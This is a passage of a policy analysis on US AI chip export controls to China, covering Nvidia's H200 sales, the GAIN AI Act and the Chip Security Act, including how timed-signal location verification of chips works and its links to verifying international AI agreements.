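Nvidia's position in China depends on its software as much as its chips. Most AI programmers write for its CUDA platform, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and testing a lot of code. Huang argues that as long as Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, the models and tools they create will run best on American hardware, wherever people use them. If Washington keeps Nvidia out, Huawei gets a large home market to itself and can use the revenue to improve its chips and then sell them abroad.

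Huang repeated the argument in remarks prepared for House investigators on 1 December 2026, warning against "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology in which Huawei became the leading supplier. EconoTimes reports that he had earlier valued China's AI market at $50 billion. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding it was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

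He is right that dependence on American chips would give Washington leverage, and Chinese officials seem to agree, since they are trying hard to avoid it. But their efforts make the plan difficult to carry out. In July 2026 The Information reported that Beijing would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese processors to run their models. If Beijing can enforce this, Chinese developers get American chips for training, which Chinese chips do worst, and Huawei keeps its protected market for running models.

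In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) describes China's approach as buying American chips while building an industry to replace them. Beijing recently told data centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Bresnick argues that resuming sales will not persuade China to slow that effort, because it knows Washington could cut it off again at any time, as it did in April 2025.

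Feith objects to measuring success by Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. He told senators that better chips would let Chinese companies train better models and sell AI services abroad, in competition with American cloud and software companies. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could therefore grow while American companies lose market share in the products and services built on its chips.

### Do the limits slow Chinese AI?

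China makes far fewer advanced AI chips than the United States. Feith cited Institute for Progress estimates that put 2026 production at the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 Blackwell chips for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, or roughly 1% to 2% as much. Bresnick puts Huawei's capacity at less than 1% of that of its American competitors.

The Institute for Progress published these numbers while arguing against selling Blackwell chips to China. They leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors, and TSMC makes most of the "American" chips in Taiwan. But even if the estimate for Huawei were three times too low, the gap would still be very large. That gap also makes imports very important. In 16-bit arithmetic alone, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have as much computing power as about 260,000 B300s, which is more than Huawei's estimated production for the year.

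Chinese developers say they are short of chips. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources the most severe problem. Executives can exaggerate, perhaps to excuse a disappointing model, but server prices support their complaint. By October 2026 sellers in China were asking about three times as much for a server with eight H200s as a year earlier, and over three times as much again for one with Blackwell chips.

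Even so, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by only seven months on average since 2023. If compute were all that mattered, the gap should be larger, given Parrack's estimate that America has a ninefold advantage.

One explanation is that Chinese companies can get around the controls. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all computing power there. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent American chips in foreign data centres, which was legal until BIS restricted it in November 2026.

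BIS itself opened another gap in the controls in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing a Biden rule on chip exports without replacing the parts that covered Chinese companies abroad. Feith says these companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips until BIS issued a clarification a year later. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips. The small gap between American and Chinese models is therefore a poor guide to what well-enforced controls would do.

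The other explanation is that Chinese developers have learned to manage with less. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than American rivals by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. Phenomenal World goes further, arguing that either the chip ban worked and DeepSeek showed that it didn't need American hardware, or DeepSeek got the hardware and the ban failed.

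A third possibility, which fits DeepSeek's own account better, is that it was working with worse American chips. It trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market and could legally sell there until late 2023. Liang said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Scarcity may well have encouraged DeepSeek's engineers to use chips more efficiently. But DeepSeek published its methods, and an American company can use them on far more chips.

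Critics also say that the controls push China to build a chip industry sooner. The state-run Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who say this, though Chinese state media have an obvious interest in persuading Americans that the controls backfire. Allen finds better evidence. After Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Xi called for self-reliance and Beijing changed its semiconductor policy. Before any significant controls applied to the memory chip maker YMTC, it put more than 800 people, some at its suppliers, to work full-time on replacing American technology.

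That last detail supports both sides. Fear of controls clearly increased China's desire to replace American suppliers, but that fear began early and is unlikely to disappear just because Nvidia can sell a particular chip. Allen also points out that China came to dominate solar cells, where America had no export controls. He thinks progress depends more on how difficult a technology is than on whether Washington restricts it. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has been stuck for years at the 7-nanometre generation without the Dutch machines it tried to buy in 2018.

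The limits seem to have deprived Chinese developers of a lot of computing power and probably delayed them by some months. Bresnick calls them "a delaying tactic", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long the delay would have been with fewer leaks, or how much of it the H200 sales would have undone if Beijing had let the chips in.

### Why Trump could ignore the objections

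Opponents of the sales had good arguments and support in both parties, but they did not control the licences. Congress could have taken the decision away from the president, but its negotiators dropped a chip measure from the defence bill at almost the same time as Trump approved H200 sales to China.

Bresnick writes that Beijing's controls on rare earths "spooked" Washington into a truce over technology. Washington's concessions went beyond chips. In 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have extended its restrictions on blacklisted Chinese companies to any business they owned at least half of. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate, according to Feith. He added that the department was on course in 2026 to add fewer companies to its blacklist than in any year of the past decade.

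Presenting export controls as a security measure had helped safety advocates find allies, but it did little to prevent this. The president decides how to weigh one security interest against another, and a supply of metals for motors and missiles is also a security interest. Trump could approve the sales without disputing that China was a rival.

The hawks did win the fight over the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip that the company also wanted to sell to China. Trump had said before the October 2025 summit that he might discuss Blackwell with Xi, but The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials talked him out of it. In November 2025, Trump said that China would not get the most advanced chips. The cabinet members who reportedly dissuaded him favored selling less to China for reasons that had little to do with AI safety.

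## The GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

While Trump was letting Nvidia sell the H20 to China, Senator Jim Banks was looking for a way to limit those sales without telling the president he was wrong. On 2 September 2025 he and Elizabeth Warren filed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for AI chips. The Senate passed it in October as part of the defence bill, but negotiators dropped it in December.

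### What a chipmaker would have had to certify

The *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (Congressional Record, 2025) would have required a company planning to sell a covered chip to China or another country under an American arms embargo to announce the sale, including the price and quantity, where American buyers could see it. Americans would then have had at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms, and the company would have had to serve them first.

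The company also had to certify that it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one, that it did not expect the sale to cause a backlog or use up production capacity that would otherwise serve Americans, and that it was not giving foreigners a better price. If it could not certify all of this, BIS had to refuse the licence. This rule was stricter than a presumption of denial, which leaves officials some discretion.

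The backlog condition mattered most. Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to Alibaba and no American company wanted any of them. Nvidia would still have had to turn Alibaba away if American companies were waiting for a comparable chip. In a severe shortage, the bill would have worked much like a ban.

Banks and Warren also made sure to cover the H20. Its processing score of about 2,370 is just below one of their limits, which applied to chips scoring 2,400 or more (together with a test of how densely the chip packs its computing power). But they separately covered any chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1.4 terabytes a second, and the H20 has about 4 terabytes a second.

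A non-binding section of the GAIN AI Act said the Commerce Department should deny export licences for the most powerful chips, including those that score 4,800 or above, whether or not Americans were waiting for them.

### Why "America First"

Banks told the podcaster Steve Bannon that his bill was "simply an American first amendment", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). John Moolenaar, who sponsored the House version, called it "America First Chip Policy in action", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill aims to protect America’s leadership in AI chips*.

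The wording let Republicans support limits on chip exports without confronting Trump. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* describes China hawks who disliked the H20 sales but mostly would not challenge him over them. Banks's spokesperson told Axios that the senator trusted the president's judgment on China. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) openly described the strategy, saying the bill would let Congress take back some control over exports "without going against the president's H20 policy".

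On 9 September ARI and American Compass, the conservative economics group, wrote to the Senate in support of the bill, calling computing power the "jet fuel" of American AI companies (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). In late 2024, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out for about the next 12 months, and some analysts expected a shortage of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, to last through 2028. Chips for China would use the same scarce parts and production lines.

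The letter refers to national security several times, mostly in passing. It doesn't mention AI risks such as accidents, misuse or loss of human control, or discuss making AI companies more careful.

ARI's public statements were similar. In MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, ARI president Brad Carson says that every advanced chip sold abroad is one America can't use "to accelerate American R&D and economic growth". This is an odd argument for a group that worries about dangerous AI. The bill would mostly have moved chips from Chinese companies to American ones rather than reducing the number in use. That is safer only if American companies are more careful, or if having fewer strong competitors makes it easier to slow down.

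### Nvidia and the "doomers"

Despite the bill's patriotic wording, Nvidia attacked the people behind it. The New York Times reported in September 2025 (*Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*) that the company was portraying the Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Republicans who supported the bill were shocked.

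Nvidia's most quoted phrase, "doomer science fiction", referred to the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, as the full statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* shows. The Biden administration issued that rule in January 2025 to limit chip exports to most of the world, exempting a small group of close allies. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. Nvidia warned that the GAIN AI Act would create similar restrictions, and accused the bill's supporters of "feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply".

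The charge had some basis. Two safety groups, ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, supported the bill. Like the Diffusion Rule, Banks's amendment required a licence to send covered chips to any country outside a few favoured groups. Neuffer (2025), the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, told congressional leaders that this would extend controls to more than 140 new countries. ARI therefore overstated the bill's leniency when it told senators in its letter that the bill placed "no restrictions" on exports to partners and allies.

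But someone can support the amendment without believing that AI could escape human control. Banks already wanted to keep chips from China, and his stated reasons for the amendment were the supply of chips to American buyers and American security.

### Was there a shortage?

ARI's best evidence came from Nvidia's August 2025 earnings call, where Jensen Huang said "Everything's sold out" and named the H100 and H200. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports that Nvidia later distinguished between selling chips and renting them out through the cloud. The company also said that selling the H20 did not affect its supply of other products.

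Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that Nvidia could use the same components and factories to make more Blackwell chips for Americans. Gregory Allen of CSIS agreed that sales to China would leave fewer chips for customers elsewhere, because TSMC had not been able to make enough Nvidia chips to meet demand since 2022.

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that electricity was becoming a bigger constraint than chips. It quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who said in October that the company had been short of "the space or the power" rather than processors. Her comment is awkward for the bill's supporters, who included Microsoft.

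ARI answered that if there was no shortage, Nvidia could easily certify that Americans had enough chips and then sell to China. This argument would have been convincing if the certificate had tested only for a shortage. Neuffer objected that a single American could block a sale indefinitely by expressing interest, and that officials might treat the normal production time for made-to-order chips as a backlog. Both fears were reasonable under Banks's September text.

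### The November rewrite

By early November the bill's sponsors had fixed several of these problems. The table compares Banks's amendment with the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a separate bill whose sponsors also included Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader.

| | September amendment | November bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales that need a licence** | To any country outside a few favoured groups | To companies in, or controlled from, a country of concern such as China |
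| **Chips covered** | Any above the performance limits | Only those designed or marketed for data centres |
| **Backlog** | Not defined | Documented orders or requests that the seller can't fill in a normal time |
| **Public notice** | Includes price and quantity | Need not reveal customers, contract terms, delivery dates or prices |
| **American companies operating abroad** | No special treatment | Trusted companies can send chips to their own facilities in most countries without the usual licence |

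The November bill was stricter in that it defined comparable chips as those that use a similar production process or supply. Nvidia could therefore have struggled to argue that a queue for Blackwell chips had nothing to do with the H20.

The exemption for trusted companies was valuable to firms that build data centres around the world. To qualify, a company had to keep most of its computing power in the United States and pass security checks. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic liked this clause, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). The exemption may explain why Microsoft supported a bill about chip shortages while saying that its own problem was electricity.

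Critics still thought the bill would hurt American chipmakers. Brookings argued that Chinese buyers would be reluctant to negotiate seriously for chips that an American could claim at the last minute, which would push prices down. Foreign chipmakers could also learn about pending deals from the public notices and make competing offers. The privacy clause weakens this objection, since competitors would not see the price. A chipmaker with a queue of Americans willing to pay full price would also lose little.

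Brookings was more persuasive on the backlog test. A company had to certify that it could not "reasonably foresee" a sale causing a backlog in the next 12 months. If TSMC then had a production problem, officials might decide in hindsight that the company should have expected it.

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, responds to the version the Senate passed in October. Howell called the bill protectionist, said it revived key features of the Diffusion Rule, and warned that paperwork would slow deliveries to everyone. The comparison with the Diffusion Rule fits the November bill less well, because that version dropped the worldwide licence requirement and made some exports to friendly countries easier. The charge of protectionism is harder to answer, since supporters argued for the bill mainly by saying that Americans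 should get chips first.

### How the bill lost

On 9 October the Senate passed its defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20. The act was in a package of supposedly uncontroversial amendments and senators did not vote on it separately, so the result is not a clear measure of support for it. The House had passed its own defence bill in September without the act.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was already urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure in September, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). By 20 November, White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject the bill, even though its "America first" wording was designed to appeal to the administration, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025).

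On 3 December Huang met Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) reports that John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped the second meeting because he did not consider Huang an objective source. "He's got more money than the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost," Kennedy said. That day, news also broke that negotiators had left the bill out. Huang called their decision "wise" and the bill "even more detrimental" than Biden's rule, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

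The chip measure most likely failed because Nvidia and the White House both fought it. The White House had already been lobbying for more than two months by the time of Huang's visit, so the visit alone does not explain the defeat. The bill's absence from the House text does not explain it either. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) describes a limit on American investment in Chinese technology that was also in the Senate version and missing from the House one. Restrictions of that kind made it into the final defence bill.

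### What the supporters kept

The campaign won the support of some powerful companies. In the autumn MacKenzie had told Transformer that AI companies were afraid to speak up because Nvidia could "move you to the back of the line". Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025) said that by mid-November Microsoft publicly supported the bill, Amazon had privately told Senate staff that it did too, and Anthropic also supported it. Meta and Google took no position. Nvidia could no longer claim to speak for the whole industry, although its new opponents had their own commercial reasons for supporting the bill.

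The administration also kept some of the bill's ideas, but used them as conditions for allowing sales to China, when the bill's supporters had wanted them to restrict sales. Besides the promise of no delays for American customers, BIS's January 2026 terms for H200 sales made exporters certify that production for China would not displace production for Americans. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says the rule "borrows heavily from concepts in the GAIN AI Act".

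The Council doubts that BIS could prove a certificate false. The GAIN AI Act would have had a similar weakness, but its public notices would have let American buyers contradict the seller. BIS left out both the notices and the right to buy first.

The supporters also carried a tested bill and a bipartisan partnership into the next year. Banks was still promoting the GAIN AI Act in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). By then he and Warren were also working on a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block some chip exports. Warren announced it in February after meeting Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and said they had discussed AI safety as well as chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). When Banks got the OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's next defence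 bill in July, he said the act would "reinforce President Trump's policy", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

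## The Chip Security Act: checking where exported chips are

The Chip Security Act is about where AI chips go after they are sold, whereas the GAIN AI Act was about who gets to buy them. Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate in May 2025. A week later, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, introduced a similar bill in the House with six colleagues from both parties, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

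The bill would make exporters check that their chips had not ended up in China. Some AI safety advocates hope the same method could one day verify compliance with an international limit on AI, including one China had agreed to.

### Smuggling estimates and prosecutions

On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called smuggling to China "just a fact" and worried that his office had found only a small part of it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* quotes Kessler and says that about 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled into China in 2024.

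GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smuggled chips provide up to 40% of China's computing power for training AI and up to 30% for running it. GeoComply sells location checks and would profit from the bill, but the estimate isn't its own. All such estimates are rough. The smuggling estimate Feith gave senators had a range from less than half that figure to more than double it.

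Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on risks from advanced AI, told Transformer how smugglers usually get chips into China. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment can be a handful of chips or 10,000.

GeoComply lists several large cases that American prosecutors brought in the second half of 2025. In August they charged two Chinese nationals with conspiring to send China tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips without licences. In November they charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export thousands of Nvidia chips through Malaysia and Thailand. In December they arrested two businessmen who had allegedly used straw purchasers (people who buy goods for a hidden customer).

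The most important case came in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. One was a co-founder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China*, from the hardware news site Wccftech, links to a report that valued the chips at $2.5 billion.

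*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that the defendants sent the servers to China and put non-working replicas in their place before inspectors arrived, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If the charges are true, telling suppliers to vet their customers more carefully would have done little good, because senior people at the supplier were involved in the scheme.

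### What the bill requires, and how it softened

Foster's first idea was more drastic than the House bill. Shortly before the bill appeared, he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up.

The bill he and Huizenga introduced was milder, but still fairly strict. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as published by Huizenga's office, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled AI chips before export. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce would also study additional security mechanisms and could later require them.

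The House Rules Committee's marked-up July draft, *Chip Security Act* (2025), shows how much of this the drafters were willing to give up.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Draft of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for the requirement** | 180 days | One year |
| **How an exporter can comply** | Equip the chip with location verification | Use timed signals, on-site audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, or another method that Commerce accepts |
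| **Chips covered** | All those in the controlled categories | Commerce may limit the rule to chips marketed for AI data centres |
| **What Commerce must study** | Includes checks on what a chip is computing, and ways to change how smuggled chips work | Drops both of these by name |

The July draft also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require new location hardware or a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely. Foster's idea of chips that can block their own startup was thus first a proposed rule, then a subject for study, and was finally dropped from the bill.

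The version that went through committee in March 2026 kept the main concessions. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible ways to comply. The office expected BIS to need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million over six years. According to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), the bill still required reports of suspected diversion and a study of later improvements, but it did not allow the mandated mechanisms to affect how well a chip worked.

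An American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia might therefore never install tracking software. It could instead certify from time to time that it still had all its chips, provided Commerce believed it controlled them.

### How a timed signal limits a chip's distance

Most proposals for locating an AI chip measure how long it takes to respond to a message. Satellite navigation is a poor alternative because its signals are weak inside data centres and a dishonest owner could fake them.

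IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper that much of the later work builds on, explains the method. Each chip contains a secret key. A trusted server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip replies with a message signed with its key. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and records how long the exchange took.

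Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 km per millisecond. Since the message has to travel both ways, the chip can be at most 100 km from the landmark for each millisecond the reply takes.

Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and the landmark is in Singapore. If a chip's reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km from the landmark and can't be in China. If someone moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, the signal would have to travel 5,200 km there and back, so the reply would take at least about 26 milliseconds.

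One landmark limits the chip to a circle. With several landmarks, the chip must be somewhere in the area where their circles overlap.

Real networks are slower than this because cables go around mountains and along coasts, and messages queue at busy routers. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is. In an IAPS example using a landmark in Osaka, a message from Tokyo, about 400 km away, took 4.7 milliseconds in one direction, so the chip could have been up to 933 km from Osaka. This was still close enough to rule out China. A message from Shanghai, about 1,350 km from Osaka, took 24 milliseconds, which raised the possible distance to more than 4,800 km.

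The delays can also be out of proportion to distance. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is near the landmark. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip could be in China or in Malaysia on a bad connection. Landmarks also need to be close to the data centres they check, especially near China. A landmark 150 km from the Chinese border would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China, and even a small delay would make the test inconclusive.

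### Costs, blind spots and the chip industry's objections

The software looks cheap to develop and run. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that development would cost less than $1 million and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the chip prices implied by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's smuggling estimate, $12.5 million would buy roughly 300 chips.

The think tank CSET, whose papers came before the 2022 chip controls, is more cautious in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). Its researchers think timed signals backed by physical inspections are the best available method. They call the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expect the system to produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive. But they also found significant shortcomings, which they thought had been neglected in the debate.

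A chip has to be running and connected to respond. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method would not detect a diversion while chips were in a truck or a warehouse. Some data centres are also cut off from the internet for security reasons, which is one argument for allowing audits.

Another problem is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running an American company's cloud service or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The location check would give the same result in both cases. Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad would pass the check without cheating.

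Tampering is harder to judge. IAPS thinks a well-equipped adversary could sometimes mislead the system, but compares the system to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. This is a sensible standard for catching smugglers, who have to make a profit and would rather avoid attention, but it is less reassuring if the adversary is a government.

Audits have weaknesses too, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest. GeoComply cites a report in The Information that thousands of Blackwell chips used by DeepSeek had passed inspection in foreign data centres before the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China. If the chips had been sending regular signals, a break in the signals could have been detected, but it would not have shown where the chips had gone.

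Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a tenth of a shipment is missing, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or similar office. Data centres already replace faulty chips routinely, so the disruption should be small.

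The chip industry mainly objects that Congress would be writing unproven technology into law. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could weaken trust in American chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises a similar concern that badly designed rules could weaken trust. A foreign government might wonder what else an American company could do with a chip that responds to its messages, and any new feature could give hackers another way in.

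Nvidia's behaviour makes the claim that location checks are infeasible hard to believe. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked. But in December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres.

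A year later, Nvidia said it would require some foreign "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) to use the tool so that BIS could audit where the chips were, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). A chipmaker that runs its own checks has a conflict of interest, because it may find that a good customer is a smuggler. CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers.

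### A unanimous committee and its unusual supporters

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Huizenga's office. It was one of 20 measures the committee advanced that day. The chairman, Brian Mast, said, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race," in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). John Moolenaar said the bill would put President Trump's AI Action Plan into effect.

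Moolenaar had a point, because the White House plan of July 2025 called for the government to explore location verification for AI chips. Unlike the supporters of the GAIN AI Act, he and Huizenga could quote the administration's policy. Their bill also left the president's licensing decisions alone. It would help BIS find smuggled chips, and nobody in Washington, including the chipmakers, defends smuggling.

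The bill can do less for either camp if Washington allows chip sales to China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location verification only makes sense if Washington wants to restrict China's access to chips. If Trump licenses a chip for a buyer in Shenzhen, verifying its location only confirms that it arrived there.

FDD Action, the hawkish lobbying group, urged members of Congress to vote for the bill because America was in "a global AI arms race" with the Chinese Communist Party. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, supported it for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The tracking industry later supported it too. In June 2026, NBC News reported that GeoComply and five other companies had signed a letter to congressional leaders arguing that better security would make American chipmakers more competitive (*Bill that would mandate AI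 chip location tracking gains industry support*). Like Nvidia, which hoped to avoid the burden of tracking, these companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, since they hoped to sell the service.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued for the bill in much the same style as the hawks. It cited Chinese missile simulations, the surveillance of Uyghurs and America's lead in the AI race, and compared selling chips to China with selling it F-35 fighters. It didn't mention AI escaping human control. It also argued that reliable tracking could let American companies export more chips, because BIS would have less need for broad restrictions. That argument appeals to Republicans, but it is strange coming from people who think the world is safer when fewer companies can train the most powerful models.

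### From smuggling to treaties

Safety advocates have a reason to accept that trade. If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would want to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and what they were computing. A treaty could not rely on promises about this, and no government is likely to sign one until there is a way to check.

Avellar and Grunewald say openly that methods developed to enforce export controls could later monitor international agreements on AI. Enforcement would let engineers test those methods on real chips, against people trying to cheat, before a treaty depended on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists location tracking by timed signals among its tools and rates it highly feasible but not very precise. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI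 Development* (2025) describes the same exchange of signals between chips and landmarks. IAPS adds that regulators could look for large groups of chips in one area, which might mean someone was training a large model there.

But a treaty would have to verify more than where chips are. A thousand chips in a declared data centre could be answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, and a location check would not show which. The May 2025 bill would have required the Commerce Department to study workload verification, which means checking what chips are computing, but the July draft removed that requirement. Hawks could give it up without losing much, since a smuggled chip is illegal whatever it computes, but for a treaty it may matter more than anything left in the bill.

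A treaty would also have to deal with undeclared chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors who concentrated on declared sites missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. In China, undeclared chips would include smuggled chips and Huawei chips that contain no American key.

The Chip Security Act applies to exports, and the version Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), explicitly excludes domestic chips. An agreement with China would also have to cover chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. American AI companies would probably object, and so might hawks who like tracking foreign data centres.

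### Beijing's complaint about back doors

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking features and back doors (hidden ways into a system) in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and that building in either would be a bad idea. Transformer reports that the Chip Security Act appears to have added to Beijing's concerns.

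Beijing had other reasons to complain, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but it also had grounds for concern. Two months earlier, Foster had publicly proposed chips that would not start without a licence. IAPS had written that governments might later combine location checks with remote shutdown. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* relates an August Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips. The devices were in selected shipments under investigation and had nothing to do with how the chips worked, but that was unlikely to reassure a Chinese official who already suspected Nvidia.

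Timed signals alone are much less intrusive, since they give a rough distance and don't reveal a user's data. The drafters' promise not to require a kill switch may also help, although China would have to believe a later Congress would keep it.

Arms control offers an encouraging precedent, in which a tool built for use against a rival became part of an agreement with it. The United States developed spy satellites to find out what the Soviet Union was hiding. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two governments agreed to use such means to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's.

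But each country owned its satellites and could trust its own photographs. Under the system Washington is considering, China would have to trust an American company's keys and software, and servers approved by the American office that enforces the chip controls. America would have worries too, because the landmark servers would need to be near the Chinese data centres whose chips they verify, and IAPS warns that the Chinese army could get at servers inside China.

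The timing method doesn't depend on who made the chip. Huawei could put keys in its own processors, and the two governments could agree on software both had examined and landmarks both could inspect. This would be nearly a new system, though it would draw on experience with the old one.

Whether China would still want to build it with America is harder to predict. If the bill persuades Chinese companies that American chips are being used to spy on them, they will have another reason to switch to Huawei, and fewer of their chips will contain a mechanism that Americans know how to check.

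## The 2027 defence bill and the Megaspeed affair

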